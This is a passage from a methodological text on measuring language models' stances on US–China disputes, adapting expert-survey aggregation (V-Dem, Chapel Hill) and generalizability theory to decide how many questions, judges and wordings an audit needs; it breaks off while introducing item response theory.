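Maestas, Buttice and Stone (2014) found that including less expert raters gives better estimates than asking only the best experts, as Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) report in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*. This can happen because averaging reduces error. If the best expert's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, four others' have a standard deviation of 1.5, and all the errors are independent, then the error of the five experts' average has a standard deviation of √((1 + 4 × 2.25) ÷ 25) = 0.63. The best experts are also hard to identify in advance. *What makes experts reliable?* (2019) found little consistent relationship between reliability and most personal characteristics, although attentive, confident experts who knew the context tended to be more reliable.

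### The mean and the median

Suppose seven experts place a party on a scale from 0 (economic left) to 10 (economic right), and their ratings are 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 8 and 9. The mean is 29 ÷ 7 = 4.1, a moderate position that no expert chose. The median, or middle rating in order, is 3, which is close to the five low ratings but doesn't reveal the two high ones. Reporting that five experts gave ratings around 2.4 and two around 8.5 describes the responses better than either number.

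The mean and median also change differently when experts revise their answers. If one of the experts who answered 2 switches to 8, the mean rises to 5.0 and the median stays at 3. If a second does the same, the mean rises to 5.9 but the median rises to 8.

Lindstädt and colleagues show that Chapel Hill experts used almost the entire economic scale to rate France's National Front, with one cluster of ratings around 2 to 3 and another around 8 to 10. Poland's Civic Platform had a similar mean rating, but its experts agreed that it was a centre-right party. Anyone who saw only the means would have thought the two parties were alike.

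Lindstädt and colleagues prefer the median or the mode (the most common rating) partly because the mean is biased near the ends of a scale. Suppose a party's true position is 10, and five experts judge it with errors of −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2. The scale stops at 10, so they answer 8, 9, 10, 10 and 10. The median is still 10, but the mean is 9.4 because the scale cuts off the upward errors. In their simulations of 100 parties, extra experts reduced the noise in the mean but not its bias. The median recovered the true positions almost perfectly with five to 20 experts.

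Lindstädt and colleagues also simulated a divided profession, in which about a third of the experts placed some extreme parties at the opposite end of the scale from the majority. The mean was the most biased, but the median and mode were biased too. This result depends on counting the majority's view as the truth, which they acknowledge is a choice.

The choice of average can affect published findings. When Lindstädt and colleagues repeated a study of how citizens notice parties' shifts on European integration, the main effect fell from 0.26 with the mean to 0.15 with the median and was no longer statistically significant. They resampled the experts only for the median version, so the added noise may explain some of the fall.

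Hooghe and colleagues found that an outlier-resistant mean correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the simple mean. Lindstädt and colleagues later found that replacing the mean with the median or mode made at least two parties swap places in 20–50% of countries, depending on the year and the scale. Both results can hold because parties span the whole scale, so the correlation stays high even if a few disputed parties move.

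When stance is scored from −2 to +2, the median can hide a lean that only a minority of coders see. If five coders give an answer 0, 0, 0, +1 and +1, the median is 0 and the mean is +0.4. If every answer in the audit split this way, the medians would average 0 even though two of the five coders saw a lean every time. A sensible default is to use the mean for the overall stance score, recalculate it with medians, and look at the individual scores if the two results differ.

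An auditor who needs only a label can use a majority vote of the coders. In *NATO Gets High Marks From Member States*, Pew Research Center similarly classifies a party as populist if it qualifies on at least two of three measures, one of which comes from the Chapel Hill survey.

### Estimating each expert's thresholds and reliability

Means and medians treat a rating of 3 as the same judgement whoever gives it. V-Dem instead uses a measurement model, a statistical method for combining ratings. Pemstein and colleagues assume that each expert perceives a country's true level with some error, then chooses a rating by comparing that perception with personal thresholds. One expert may require a cleaner record than another before moving from 2 ("occasional" killings) to 3 ("a few isolated cases"). Experts also differ in reliability, with some typically making larger errors than others.

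probability of a rating = F((upper threshold − true level) ÷ typical error) − F((lower threshold − true level) ÷ typical error)

The two thresholds mark where that rating begins and ends for that expert, and F is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

Suppose a country's true level is 0.5. Expert A switches from a rating of 2 to a rating of 3 at a level of 0.3, and expert B switches at 0.8. Both perceive the level equally well, with a typical error of 0.3, but A has a 75% chance of rating the country 3 or higher and B has only a 16% chance. Expert C has the same threshold as A but a typical error of 1.5, and has a 55% chance of giving a 3 or higher. That is close to a coin toss, so C's rating provides little information about the country.

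The software estimates these thresholds and errors together with the countries' levels, using the pattern of all the ratings. If an expert usually rates a country one step below colleagues, but the expert's ratings rise and fall with theirs, the software estimates strict thresholds for that expert and corrects for them. If an expert's ratings bear little relation to the others', the software estimates a large error and gives those ratings less weight.

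The data are sparse, so the method also needs starting assumptions. It assumes that experts' thresholds do not differ enormously, especially within a country. It also starts each country's score at the average of its ratings, weighted by the experts' confidence, and adjusts it if the data justify a change.

The Dutch scores for political killings show why the starting point matters. With simple averages, the margins of error were so wide that the range for the Nazi occupation overlapped with the range for every other period. The measurement model clearly separated the occupation from the other periods. But when Pemstein and colleagues gave every country the same neutral starting point, the model pulled the peacetime scores towards the middle. The score for 2013–14 even fell, although that was the only period in which every expert agreed there were no political killings.

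Experts often rate an uneventful decade once and apply that rating to all ten years. Counting each year separately would make the experts look very consistent, so V-Dem treats any period in which no expert changed a rating as one observation. An auditor should likewise count a judge model's scores for 100 nearly identical repeats as one observation.

Pemstein and colleagues cite tests by Marquardt and Pemstein, two of the method's developers, in which simple averages could be inaccurate and the measurement model did as well as the alternatives or better. Marquardt and Pemstein varied their assumptions about how experts err, but always assumed that each case has one true level. In the example of seven experts, the measurement model could shift the two high ratings if the same two experts had also rated other parties unusually high. If they had rated other parties like everyone else, the model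 would still produce a single position, with a wide margin of error, and the result would not show the two camps.

### Putting experts on the same scale

Most V-Dem experts rate only one country, which makes comparisons between countries difficult. If Norwegian and Kenyan experts each give their own country a 3 for freedom from political killings, the two countries may be equally free from them, or the two groups may have different standards.

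V-Dem asks some experts to rate a second country over many years. About 600 or 700 of these bridge coders cover an average of 2.5 countries each. Another 350 or so experts have rated several countries for a single date. Someone who has rated both Norway and Kenya shows how the standards of the experts on each country compare, but Coppedge and colleagues found that even this many bridge coders could not fully correct for differences in standards.

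Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary cases, with no country names or dates, that every expert can rate without special knowledge. For example, a vignette might describe a state whose police kill a few political opponents a year without the government's approval. If a Norwegian expert gives it a 1 and a Kenyan expert gives it a 3, where higher scores mean more freedom, the Norwegian is the stricter rater. So if both give their own country a 3, Norway is probably freer than Kenya.

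V-Dem first used vignettes in its 2015–16 update, with 116 for 31 questions. The researchers aim each vignette at the boundary between two ratings, where it reveals most about an expert's thresholds. Some vignettes fail because experts can't agree on which of two imaginary cases is worse. The researchers look for these after each update, and in 2018 they replaced about 20% of the vignettes, choosing the worst-performing ones.

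### Telling error from ambiguity

These corrections treat disagreement as a fault in the experts, but sometimes the case itself is ambiguous. Lindstädt and colleagues suggest that most experts see a populist party's economic policies as right-wing, while some recognise its state intervention and subsidies as left-wing, and that neither group is wrong. Rovny and colleagues still find widely scattered economic placements for Europe's radical right in 2024, which they think may be because the parties are deliberately vague.

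Hooghe and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about small parties and about parties for which Europe was a minor issue, which suggests that the experts lacked information. They also disagreed more about parties that were internally divided over Europe, and in those cases the disagreement reflects the party's own division. They agreed most about extreme parties, though this may be partly because ratings near the end of a scale have less room to differ.

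Model answers can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a model writes that American chip controls respond to a real security threat but violate trade law. Three coders focus on the threat and score the answer +1, while three focus on the law and score it −1. The average is 0, the same as for an answer that takes no position. The auditor could score the answer separately on the policy's aims and methods, or publish how the coders split.

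Auditors can look at the pattern across answers to find out which kind of disagreement they have. A coder who differs from the others on many unrelated answers probably has different thresholds or is careless. If coders who normally agree split into two groups over one answer, the answer is probably ambiguous. Asking each coder to mark the sentence that decided the score also helps distinguish coders who weigh the answer differently, and so mark different sentences, from a coder who has misread a sentence.

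Human coders can also show whether judge models disagree because the text is ambiguous or because a judge is wrong. Two people agreed fairly well with each other on the 25 pairs of answers where Abboud and colleagues' two judge models disagreed most, so most of the disagreement on those pairs was probably judge error.

### Criticism of expert surveys

Experts on a country tend to read the same newspapers and each other's work. Hooghe and colleagues call it a serious concern that their survey may record "a biased professional consensus". They reply that separate expert surveys, and members of national parliaments and the European Parliament, place the parties in broadly similar positions. Ecker and colleagues also found that, on parties' left-right positions, experts and politicians agree more closely with each other than with estimates from manifestos. On European integration, however, they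 found neither the surveys nor the manifestos clearly more valid.

V-Dem makes a similar comparison. Its electoral democracy index correlates at 0.85 with Polity and 0.90 with Freedom House's political rights ratings, two other well-known measures. Coppedge and colleagues concede that such checks have limited value, because all three projects would still agree if they relied on the same mistaken reports about a country.

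Experts' backgrounds might also bias their ratings. V-Dem collects data on each expert's age, sex, education and opinions about democracy, but only country of origin consistently predicted ratings. Domestic experts gave harsher ratings than foreign ones. The measurement model partly allows for this by estimating typical thresholds for each country's experts.

In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann point out that V-Dem's experts do not record the facts behind their scores. Someone who doubts a rating can see which experts disagreed with it, identified only by code number, but not why. Maerz and Weidmann propose having language models compile background information, with references, for experts to check and rank. Audits of language models can avoid the problem more easily because their coders judge text that the auditor can publish.

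Experts will also answer questions they don't know enough about. In 2002, the Chapel Hill team asked experts which of eight European issues divided each party internally. The answers were too unreliable, so the team dropped the question from the next survey. The team also tells experts to skip any question or party they don't know well. An audit's codebook should let coders, including judge models, leave an answer unscored.

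Scores can change when the experts do. V-Dem warns users not to compare index values from different editions, because experts join, leave and revise old ratings, and the software then re-estimates every score. An auditor who replaces a judge model faces the same problem, and can address it by having the new judge rescore the old answers before comparing this year's results with last year's.

### Applying the methods to an audit

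Most parts of an expert survey have a counterpart in a stance audit:

| Expert survey | Stance audit | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Party or country | Language model | The auditor can question the model directly |
| Expert | Coder | All coders read the same text instead of relying on their own knowledge |
| Expert who rates several countries | Coder who scores several models | A judge model can usually score every model |
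| Anchoring vignette | Reference answer with a score fixed in advance | The auditor can use hundreds, because judge models don't tire |
| Published ratings by each expert | Published scores by each coder | There is rarely a reason to hide a judge model's identity |

V-Dem's hardest problem does not arise in the third row, where every judge scores every model. A strict judge is strict with all the models, so the comparison between them stays fair unless a judge favours one model. Averaging the judges' scores is then usually good enough for ranking. A measurement model is more useful when coders score different sets of answers, as human coders often do to save time.

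The auditor still needs reference answers, such as the pro-American, pro-Chinese and balanced controls described earlier, to establish where zero lies. Lindstädt and colleagues describe the differences between experts with an equation that works here too:

coder's score = shift + stretch × true position + noise

Suppose a judge gives average scores of −0.7, +0.3 and +1.3 to reference answers at −2, 0 and +2. The judge's shift is +0.3 and its stretch is 0.5, so it scores neutral answers slightly too pro-American and avoids the ends of the scale. A model that averages +0.3 from this judge is neutral, and one that averages +0.8 has a true position of (0.8 − 0.3) ÷ 0.5 = +1. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the noise, so rewriting the codebook for such a judge is better than relying on the correction.

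Audits in several languages can resemble V-Dem more closely, because if one person codes the English answers and another the Mandarin ones, their standards may differ like those of the Norwegian and Kenyan experts. Suppose a model averages +0.5 in English and −0.3 in Mandarin, a gap of 0.8. Both coders also score the same 25 reference answers, each in their own language, and average +0.1 and −0.2. Their different standards therefore account for 0.3 of the gap, leaving 0.5. If the differences between the two coders' scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.5, that correction has a margin of error of about ±0.2. A bilingual coder who scores some answers in both languages serves as a bridge coder.

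An auditor who sets the fixed scores alone builds personal opinions into the zero point. It is safer to have several people with different views of the dispute score the candidate answers, and to keep only the answers whose scores they agree on. Some candidates should be real answers from the models under test, because a judge's bias toward one model's style will not show in its scores for answers that people wrote.

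### Where the comparison fails

V-Dem's experts work separately, and its method assumes that their errors are largely independent after adjusting for their thresholds. Judge models' errors are less likely to be independent because developers train the models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on the output of other models. Two judges may therefore misread an answer in the same way. Human experts share influences too, but five scholars with different careers probably have less in common than five judge models.

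When judges make correlated errors, each additional judge adds less information. The design effect measures this loss, as it does for clustered responses. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than two. The auditor can estimate the correlation by subtracting human scores from each judge's scores on the same answers and correlating the resulting errors across judges. Using judges from different developers and countries may lower the correlation, but the auditor would need to check that it does.

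More sophisticated ways of combining scores can make a shared error worse. Suppose an answer's true score is 0. Three of five judges share a pro-American bias and give it +1, and the other two give it 0. The mean is +0.6, but the median is +1, because the median protects only against errors by a minority. A measurement model may err in the same direction. If the three judges agree on thousands of answers, it will rate them as reliable and give less weight to the two that are right. Human-coded reference answers offer some protection if the auditor fixes their scores in advance instead of letting the judges' majority determine them.

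Each wording of a question prompts the model to produce a new answer, and that answer is part of the behaviour under study. An auditor therefore should not treat wordings as if they were experts judging the model's stance, by taking the median or giving less weight to a wording whose results differ from the rest. Suppose a model scores 0 on four wordings of a question and −2 on a fifth that calls Taiwan a "province". The median is 0, even though users who write "province" get a strongly pro-Chinese answer. If the fifth wording is a fair version of the question, the auditor should keep it in the mean, which is −0.4, and report that the term changes the answer.

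The largest difference is how much each judgement covers. A Chapel Hill expert can place a party on European integration with a single number because the expert has, in effect, already averaged years of speeches, manifestos and votes. A coder in an audit judges one answer to one question. An audit that asks too few questions therefore can't place a model with five coders, even though five experts may be enough to place a party. Even if 20 coders agreed on every answer to the invented model's seven questions, the interval for US–China disputes in general would still run from about −0.39 to +0.99.

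## Calculating how many questions are needed

The invented model's interval is wide because its score varies a lot between disputes. An auditor can measure that variation in a small pilot and then calculate how many questions the full audit needs. The method is called generalizability theory, and Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 in the field of psychological and educational testing. It treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions the tester would have accepted, and estimates how well the score on the sample represents the score on the full set.

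### Where the spread in scores comes from

When several models answer the same questions, their scores differ because of each model's general lean, the questions' effects on all the models, and each model's particular reactions to single questions. Each of these contributes a variance component, measured as a squared standard deviation. If the effects are independent, the components add up:

variance of scores = V(model) + V(question) + V(model×question)

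For example, let V(model) be 0.12, V(question) 0.30 and V(model×question) 0.24. The claim determines which of these count as error. In a ranking of models, effects that all the models share cancel out, so only V(model×question) counts as error. For a claim about which way one model leans, V(question) counts too, so the total error is 0.54.

In tests of people, the equivalent of V(model×question) is large. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) calls this the most important empirical result in performance assessment, because it means people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they happen to get.

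### Estimating the components in a pilot

In generalizability theory, the pilot, or G-study, estimates the variance components. The D-study (D for "decision") then uses them to project how reliable other designs would be, without new data.

In the pilot, every model answers every question. The auditor works out what each score would be if the model had no particular reaction to the question, and subtracts that from the actual score:

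leftover = score − model's average − question's average + overall average

V(model×question) = sum of squared leftovers ÷ ((models − 1) × (questions − 1))

V(model) = variance of the models' averages − V(model×question) ÷ questions

The last line includes a subtraction because even models with identical leans would get different averages in a short pilot, just from how they react to the particular questions.

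The scores that Guey and colleagues publish for each model and topic can serve as a pilot. This calculation uses four of their topics (Taiwan, the South China Sea, Xinjiang and the Belt and Road). Grok 4.3 averages −0.05 on these, and the average for Taiwan is 0.32 above the overall average, so Grok would score +0.27 on Taiwan if it had no particular reaction to that topic. It scored +1.36, which leaves a difference of 1.09 between its actual and expected scores. The squares of all 44 of these leftovers (11 models on four topics) add up to 4.29, and dividing by 10 × 3 gives a V(model×question) of 0.14. The models' averages have a variance of 0.53. Subtracting 0.14 ÷ 4 leaves a V(model) of about 0.49.

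If the pilot collects only one response to each question, the leftover variation combines the model's reaction to the particular question with chance. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* explains that only repeated responses can separate the two. An auditor who plans to ask each question once in the main audit doesn't need to separate them, because the projection uses their sum, but won't be able to tell whether repeating questions would have helped.

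Statistical software can estimate all the components at once with a mixed model, which also handles missing answers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends a version suited to right-or-wrong scores and demonstrates it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. This version gives narrower intervals than simple averages do, provided its extra assumptions hold.

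In one of NIST's examples, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, reading tables and spotting logical fallacies. Despite the similar averages, results varied more from question to question on the table task and more between attempts at the same question on the logic task, so repeating questions would help more on the logic task.

Variance components estimated from only a few models, questions or judges are very uncertain. In Kishore's simulated data, the estimated variance in severity among three judge models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.14. Kishore suggests testing six to ten wordings of the scoring instructions, since these are easy to add, and limiting the claim to the judges used if there are only a few.

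### How many questions a ranking needs

For an audit with n questions, the generalizability coefficient R is

R = V(model) ÷ (V(model) + V(model×question) ÷ n)

Multiplying both sides by the bracket and collecting terms gives R × V(model×question) ÷ n = (1 − R) × V(model). Solving for n,

n = R ÷ (1 − R) × V(model×question) ÷ V(model)

The number of questions therefore depends only on the reliability the auditor wants and the ratio of the two components. In the first example, the ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.12 = 2. For a reliability of 0.8, R ÷ (1 − R) is 4, so the audit needs 2 × 4 = 8 questions. For a reliability of 0.9, R ÷ (1 − R) is 9, so the audit needs 2 × 9 = 18.

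| V(model×question) ÷ V(model) | R = 0.7 | R = 0.8 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.4 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| 10 | 24 | 40 | 90 |

If leans and errors both follow a bell curve, an audit with a reliability of 0.8 puts about 15% of model pairs in the wrong order. At 0.9 the figure is about 10%, and at 0.5 it is 25%. Most of the mistakes involve models with similar leans.

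The top two rows of the table use data from Guey and colleagues. On the four topics, the ratio is 0.3 for all 11 models but 1.4 for the five American models alone. Three questions would be enough to rank all 11 with a reliability of 0.9, largely because DeepSeek and Claude are so far apart, but ranking the American models would take 13. An auditor should therefore run the pilot on the models the audit will compare. These question counts are probably too low, because the four topics leave out tariffs and the dollar, on which American and Chinese models score more alike.

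The ratio can vary more than fivefold within a single study. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026) scored students' online research in several ways. Two of the scores would need four tasks per student to reach a coefficient of 0.70, which gives a ratio of about 1.7 by the formula above. Another would need about 22 tasks, which gives a ratio of about 9.4.

### The Spearman–Brown formula

Test designers have long used an equivalent formula that needs no variance components. If a test has reliability R₁, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test k times as long:

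new reliability = k × R₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

With a ratio of 2, a single question has a reliability of 1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 1/3. Making the test eight times as long gives a reliability of (8 × 1/3) ÷ (1 + 7 × 1/3) = 0.8, as before.

An auditor who has already run a pilot with 20 questions can use the results to estimate how many are needed. The auditor splits the questions at random into two sets of ten, averages each model's scores on each set, and correlates the two sets of averages across models. If the correlation is 0.6, ten questions have a reliability of 0.6 and all 20 have 0.75. Reaching 0.9 would take 60 questions. The correlation varies with the split, so it is better to average it over many random splits.

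*Clash of Languages* applied this method to 11 models' writing on 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, the researchers measured where ten neutral passages, each from a different prompt, fell between the model's own arguments for and against. They then split the passages into two sets of five. Averaged over models, the pattern across languages and topics correlated at 0.870 between the two sets, which projects to 0.930 for ten passages and 0.993 for 100. For individual combinations, the correlation between the two sets was only 0.398, and reaching 0.9 would take about 68 passages. Ten prompts were therefore plenty to measure the overall pattern but far too few to measure one model's stance on one topic in one language.

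Ranking those 11 models would be harder still, because they differ so little. In any one language, differences between models account for about 0.3% of the variance, while the prompts within each combination account for 88%. With ten passages per topic, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take roughly 80 to 130 topics, depending on how much of the prompts' effect all the models share. The intervals for the models' variance components also include zero, so the models may have no stable order.

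### How many questions a model's position needs

Measuring a model's position usually takes more questions than ranking it against other models. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested models on 100 mathematics problems, with 20 variations of each. Ten of the problems reproduced the ranking from all 100 almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.96. But with all 100, a model's score in one language still had a standard error of 2.29 percentage points, and halving that would take about 400 problems. Adding more variations of the same problems could have reduced the error by at most another 3.4%.

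To estimate an average to within a given margin, an auditor needs roughly

n = (2 × standard deviation between questions ÷ margin)²

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The exact multiplier is 1.96 for large samples and rises for small ones, which this table takes into account:

| Standard deviation between questions | Within ±0.3 | Within ±0.2 | Within ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
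| 0.4 | 10 | 18 | 64 |
| 0.7 | 24 | 50 | 191 |
| 1.0 | 46 | 99 | 387 |

To establish which way a model leans, the margin has to be smaller than the lean itself. The averages from Guey and colleagues show how much the answer can differ between groups of models. Positive scores favour the United States:

| Topic | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dollar | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |
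| Tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 | 0.84 |
| Belt and Road | +0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |
| **Mean** | **+0.12** | **−0.75** | **0.87** |
| **Standard deviation** | **0.66** | **0.38** | **0.47** |

If the seven topics are a random sample of US–China disputes, and these means and standard deviations would hold for others, about four topics would be enough to establish that the Chinese models lean towards China. The multiplier for four topics is 3.18, so the margin is 3.18 × 0.38 ÷ √4 = 0.61, which is less than 0.75. Three topics would give a margin of 0.95, which is too wide. The American models' average is much smaller and their scores vary more, so establishing which way they lean would take about 120 topics.

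Seven topics are enough to show a gap between the groups, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.30. Measuring the gap to within 0.2 would take about 24 topics.

#### Allowing for bad luck

An audit of the American models with 120 topics could still fail. Its margin would be about as large as the lean, so any sample that happened to give a slightly lower average would produce an interval that includes zero. That would happen about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the lean,

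n = 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ lean)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and 0.84 is the extra allowance for the 80% chance. For the American models this gives about 240 topics. For the Chinese models, four topics would succeed about three times in four, and five about nine times in ten. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such calculations on language model evaluations.

The figure of 120 also depends heavily on the pilot's average of +0.12, which is very uncertain, with an interval from −0.49 to +0.73. If the true average were +0.40, about 13 topics would be enough, and if it were +0.05, the audit would need nearly 700. It is better to plan around the smallest lean that would matter to the audit's readers. If that is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.66, the audit needs about 40 questions, regardless of the pilot's average. An audit of that size would probably detect a lean of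 0.3, so finding none would be evidence against a lean that large.

The standard deviation is uncertain too, so after a 12-question pilot, the number of questions needed could be anywhere from half to nearly three times the estimate. After a 30-question pilot, it could be 0.6 to 1.8 times the estimate. The auditor can recalculate the standard deviation during the main audit and add questions if the scores vary more than expected. But adding questions until the lean becomes statistically significant makes false findings more likely.

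With few questions, the auditor should first average the responses to each question, then use the small-sample multiplier. The auditor can instead use software to adjust the standard error for clustering, but Didenko and colleagues note that the adjusted standard error is too small when there are few clusters, and cite a usual minimum of about 50 clusters.

#### What the 64 repeats add

The American models' average on each topic uses 1,280 responses (5 models × 2 languages × 2 versions of the proposition × 64 repeats). Responses within each combination of model, language and version have a variance of 0.483, which comes from the randomly chosen openings and closings and from variation on the providers' servers. With one repeat instead of 64, each average would use 20 responses, and chance would add 0.483 ÷ 20 = 0.024 to the variance of 0.44 between topics. The standard error of the overall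 average would rise only from 0.250 to 0.257, while the number of responses from American models would fall from 8,960 to 140.

A single model would have only four responses per topic, so chance would matter more.

#### How far to trust the example

The seven topics, which Guey and colleagues picked by hand, are among the best-known US–China disputes. Models may take sides on obscure disputes more or less consistently than on these, so the number of questions needed could be higher or lower than calculated.

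The figures also describe groups of five models. Averaging smooths out the peculiarities of each one, so a single model's scores can vary far more between topics. On the four pilot topics, the standard deviation is 0.32 for the American group's averages and 0.96 for Grok's scores. The number of questions needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so measuring Grok's position as precisely as the group's would take about nine times as many. The calculations don't cover untested American models, and a claim about those would need more models as well as more questions.

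Because each topic has only one question, nobody can tell how much of the variation comes from the topics and how much from the particular propositions. The split affects how an auditor should spread the questions across topics.

### Several questions on each topic

With several questions per topic, the standard error of the average is

standard error = √(V(topic) ÷ topics + V(question within topic) ÷ total questions)

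Suppose the American models' variance of 0.44 is half V(topic) and half V(question within topic). Asking one question on each of 120 topics would give a standard error of 0.06. Asking 17 questions on each of seven topics, 119 in all, would give 0.18, and adding more questions on those topics could not bring it below 0.177.

An auditor would struggle to think of 120 separate disputes between the United States and China. But if the auditor defines the universe as those seven topics, weighted equally, V(topic) no longer adds error because the audit covers every topic. About 60 questions, or nine per topic, would then give a margin of error equal to the lean. The conclusion would apply only to those topics, but readers might find it easier to interpret.

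A short list of possible questions also reduces the number needed, because the sample covers a substantial part of it. If a calculation for an unlimited universe gives n₀ questions and the list contains N,

n = n₀ ÷ (1 + n₀ ÷ N)

For a list of 200 propositions, the number of questions needed falls from 120 to 75. This applies only if the auditor draws the questions at random from the list and limits the claim to that list.

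### Adding judges and wordings

Free-text answers need a longer formula, because judges also react differently to different models. For a ranking with k judges, each scoring every answer once,

n = (V(model×question) + V(rest) ÷ k) ÷ (V(model) × (1 − R) ÷ R − V(model×judge) ÷ k)

V(rest) combines chance with each judge's reactions to particular answers. If the second bracket is zero or negative, no number of questions can reach the target. With the components used earlier to illustrate the limit on a single judge (0.2 for V(model), 0.6 for V(model×question), 0.1 for V(model×judge) and 0.8 for the rest), a reliability of 0.75 takes:

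| Judges | Questions | Scores needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out of reach | – |
| 2 | 60 | 120 |
| 3 | 26 | 78 |
| 5 | 17 | 85 |

Adding a third judge cuts the number of questions needed by more than half and the number of scores by a third. Wording shared by all the questions, such as a common opening line, limits reliability in the same way.

Kishore's simulated ratings show how such a projection works. Repeated runs of the same judge with the same instructions agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94, but the coefficient for a single score was only 0.74. It rose to 0.87 with one call to each of three judge models, and to 0.91 with six calls, using two wordings of the instructions with each judge. Sixty calls, with four wordings, three judges and five repeats, raised it to 0.94.

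These coefficients apply to rankings. Judging which side of zero a model is on requires the stricter dependability coefficient, which also counts the overall severity of judges and wordings as error. That coefficient was 0.67 for a single score and 0.87 for the six calls.

The result also depends on whether it is meant to generalize to other judge models or apply only to the ones used. With four wordings and three judges, the coefficient was 0.93 when generalizing to any suitable judge model and 0.98 when considering only those three.

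### Intervals that leave out judges and wordings

Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the usual 95% interval reflects only the variation between questions or repeats. It leaves out the error from the choice of judge and wording, and this omission becomes more serious as the number of questions grows. Messing has measured this problem on real data.

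Suppose scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.7, and judges typically score 0.2 too high or too low. An auditor who uses one judge and 50 questions would report a margin of ±0.19, and about 62% of such intervals would contain the true average. With 500 questions, the margin would shrink to ±0.06 and only 24% of intervals would contain the true average. With 5,000 questions, only 8% would, because adding questions narrows the interval without reducing the judge's error.

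Messing found the same pattern with judge models that compared chatbots' answers. With one judge and one wording, the usual intervals were reasonably accurate for 100 comparisons, but for 2,000 comparisons only 78% of the intervals contained the true value. Intervals that accounted for variation between judges and wordings contained it at least 95% of the time. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the intervals should have been two to three times as wide. If the claim concerns only a fixed panel of judges, however, the corrected intervals are wider than necessary and contain the true value 99–100% of the time.

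The best use of extra money depends on how the audit scores its answers. On a safety benchmark where judge models rated 141 responses, three components involving the judges made up 73% of the variance. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much as the original cut it by only another 5%.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and wording for less than 3%. According to Messing's projection, it was best to add questions first, and to add wordings only once there were no new questions left. On the same budget, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as following the projection.

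A stance audit with fixed options is closer to MMLU, though Guey and colleagues still needed a judge for 7.6% of their responses. An audit that scores free text is closer to the safety benchmark, and might gain more from a second and third judge than from doubling its questions. Neither benchmark measures geopolitical stance, so the auditor should still run a pilot.

The pilot's wordings must all ask for the same kind of answer. Messing excluded one MMLU wording that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because many responses to it were cut off before they gave an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance from under 3% to 70%. Researchers following the resulting projection would have used their budget on more wordings, when the problem was a fault in one prompt.

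## Reporting the result and judging a published audit

Before publishing a result, an auditor should find out how much it depends on particular questions. The auditor can do several checks by recalculating the result from the existing scores, without collecting new answers.

### Checks for a small set of questions

The simplest check is to drop one topic at a time and recompute the result. Across the seven topics in Guey and colleagues' study, American models averaged 0.87 points more pro-American than Chinese models. The gap rises to 0.99 without the dollar and falls to 0.76 without Taiwan, and dropping any other topic changes it less, so no single topic creates the gap. The American models' own average of +0.12 is much less stable. Dropping the dollar raises it to +0.31, and dropping either Taiwan or semiconductors lowers it to zero.

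Drawing smaller sets of topics shows what a shorter audit might have found. There are 35 ways to choose three of the seven topics. An auditor who chose the dollar, tariffs and semiconductors would report a gap of 0.45, while one who chose the South China Sea, Xinjiang and Taiwan would report 1.25. The Chinese models are the more pro-Chinese group in all 35 sets, but the size of the gap varies by a factor of nearly three. In about a third of the sets, the American models fall on the Chinese side of zero.

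Splitting the questions in half tests whether the ranking of models holds up, but the result depends on how the topics are divided. If one half contains Taiwan, tariffs and the Belt and Road, the 11 models' averages correlate at 0.89 with their averages on the other four topics. If one half contains the three economic topics (tariffs, semiconductors and the dollar), the correlation is 0.61. GPT-5.3, for example, ranks third most pro-American on the four non-economic topics and eighth on the economic ones. Random splits estimate how well another mixed set of questions would reproduce the ranking, while a split by subject tests whether the same ranking holds for economic and non-economic topics.

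None of these checks replaces the interval. The popular bootstrap method draws seven topics from the original seven, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap thousands of times. Here it gives a range of about 0.55 to 1.19, whereas the small-sample formula gives 0.43 to 1.30. With so few topics, the bootstrap makes the result look more certain than it is. Redrawing questions also can't reveal an error they all share. When Anand resampled questions alone, the margins for comparing two systems were 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow because they ignored differences between judges.

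### Short forms

An auditor who tests new models every month may want a short form, a small set of questions that gives nearly the same result as a long one. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, offers a way to choose it. A common version gives each model a position and each question two numbers, a position and a discrimination:

probability of a pro-American answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−discrimination × (model's position − question's position)))

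A model at the question's position is equally likely to answer either way. Discrimination is how steeply the probability changes around that point. Together they determine how much an answer adds to what the auditor knows about the model's position:

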